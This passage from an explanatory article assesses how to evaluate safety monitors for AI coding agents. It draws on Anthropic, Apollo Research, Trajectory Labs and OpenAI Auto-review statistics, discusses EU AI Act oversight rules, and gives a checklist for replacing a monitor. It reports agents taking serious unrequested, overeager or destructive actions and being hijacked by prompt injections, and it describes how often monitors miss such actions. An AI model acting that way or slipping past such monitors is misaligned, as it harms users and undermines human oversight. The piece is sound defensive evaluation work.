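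Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode, but only among sessions its safety systems had flagged. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions of each type, and the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. The flagged sessions would then include 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. The comparison reverses whenever auto mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flags each type. Users also chose their own mode, so the tasks may have differed. The gap held at every level of severity tested, so it probably doesn't depend on how Anthropic defined serious harm, but it could still come from differences in flagging rates or tasks. The figures do support the narrower conclusion that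 serious harm users hadn't explicitly requested occurs even when people approve actions by hand.

Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, is a better example of how to test an update. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Reporting these figures separately shows what the update made worse as well as what it improved. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic warns that this is not the rate on real traffic.

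A good test result can also be due to the agent rather than its monitor. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against Anthropic's models with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks off, so the monitor had almost nothing to stop. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was easier to hijack, so the same test does measure its monitor. Auto-review cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.03% to 5.83%. A company that wants to test its monitor should feed it harmful actions directly instead of relying on the agent to attempt them.

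OpenAI's 99.1% approval rate means that Auto-review rarely interrupts work, but it is not evidence of safety, because a reviewing agent that approved everything would score 100%. Some of the 0.9% of refusals may have been correct, because users may have approved harmful requests without reading them. Trębacz and colleagues also report a 99.93% approval rate across all actions, but most of that comes from actions the sandbox allowed without review. In their illustration, 92.8% of actions needed no review, so the overall rate would still be 96.4% if Auto-review refused half of all requests.

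Auto-review caught 90.3% of the overeager actions in the synthetic safety cases, so it can recognise most such actions of the kinds its developers thought of. This doesn't show that it is better than Anthropic's classifier, which caught 83% of a different set. The 99.3% for prompt injections depends on the categories chosen, and falls to 90.2% once destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, those cases were mislabelled, and correcting the labels before the test would have given a more useful figure.

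They also report 96.1% recall on a benchmark where the monitor succeeds if it would reject any action in a harmful session, so false alarms raise the score. A monitor that refused 0.9% of requests at random would reject at least one request in 36% of 50-request sessions. A stricter test would count a success only if the monitor rejects the harmful step or an earlier one that leads to it.

### The EU AI Act

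The European Union's AI Act sets requirements on automation bias and feedback loops for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who gets public benefits. A monitor built into a recruitment agent could fall under the Act as part of that system, but a coding agent's monitor isn't high-risk merely because it is a monitor.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable these people to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much. The Act doesn't set a maximum miss rate for reviewers or require planted test cases. Research on automation bias gives little reason to think that a warning on the approval screen would work on its own, and a measured miss rate would be much better evidence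 of effective oversight.

Article 15 applies to high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale or into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must address any such feedback loop with suitable measures. A monitor like Hedwig, which learns from each verdict, fits this description if it is part of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether the rule covers a monitor that developers retrain offline and release as a new version, although the same loop can arise there.

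Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published in July, postponed both. According to the law firm VdA, the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those that are embedded in products or serve as their safety components from 2 August 2028.

### An acceptance checklist

The cheap tests come first, and the new monitor controls nothing until step 8.

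1. **Set the pass marks.** Decide how many needless reviews one missed harm is worth, and the lowest acceptable recall for each serious kind of harm. Record both before anyone runs the new monitor.
2. **Seal a test set.** Include confirmed denials, harmful actions found among approvals, audit finds with their weights, and traced incidents. Use cases from after the training period, and keep them away from anyone who tunes the monitor.
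3. **Replay the old log.** Give the new monitor only what it would have had when each action was pending. Read every confirmed harmful action that it would allow, since there will be few enough to discuss one by one.
4. **Test it on harmful actions directly.** Have people who didn't build the monitor write the cases, and include kinds of harm that are absent from the log. Report these results separately from those on real actions.
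5. **Run both monitors side by side.** Let the old one make the decisions while the new one only scores. Log both scores, both versions and the complete input for every action.
6. **Sample the disagreements.** Draw random actions from those that only the new monitor flags and those that only the old one flags, then mix them so that reviewers can't tell which monitor flagged what. If the new monitor flags something that could do serious damage, escalate it at once instead of leaving it to the sample.
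7. **Audit what neither monitor flags.** Report an upper limit on the harm there, even if the audit finds none.
8. **Hand over a random share of sessions.** Start with work that is easy to undo. Compare confirmed harm and needless escalations per 100,000 actions, and plant the same test cases in both queues to check whether reviewers' miss rates have changed.
9. **Apply the pass marks from step 1.** If the result is too uncertain to decide, collect more cases from the group that contributes most to the uncertainty. Don't switch just because the new monitor's average is higher if it fails on one serious kind of harm.
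10. **Keep a way back.** After the switch, leave the old monitor scoring in the background for several weeks, continue the random audit, and agree in advance what result would make the company return to the old monitor.
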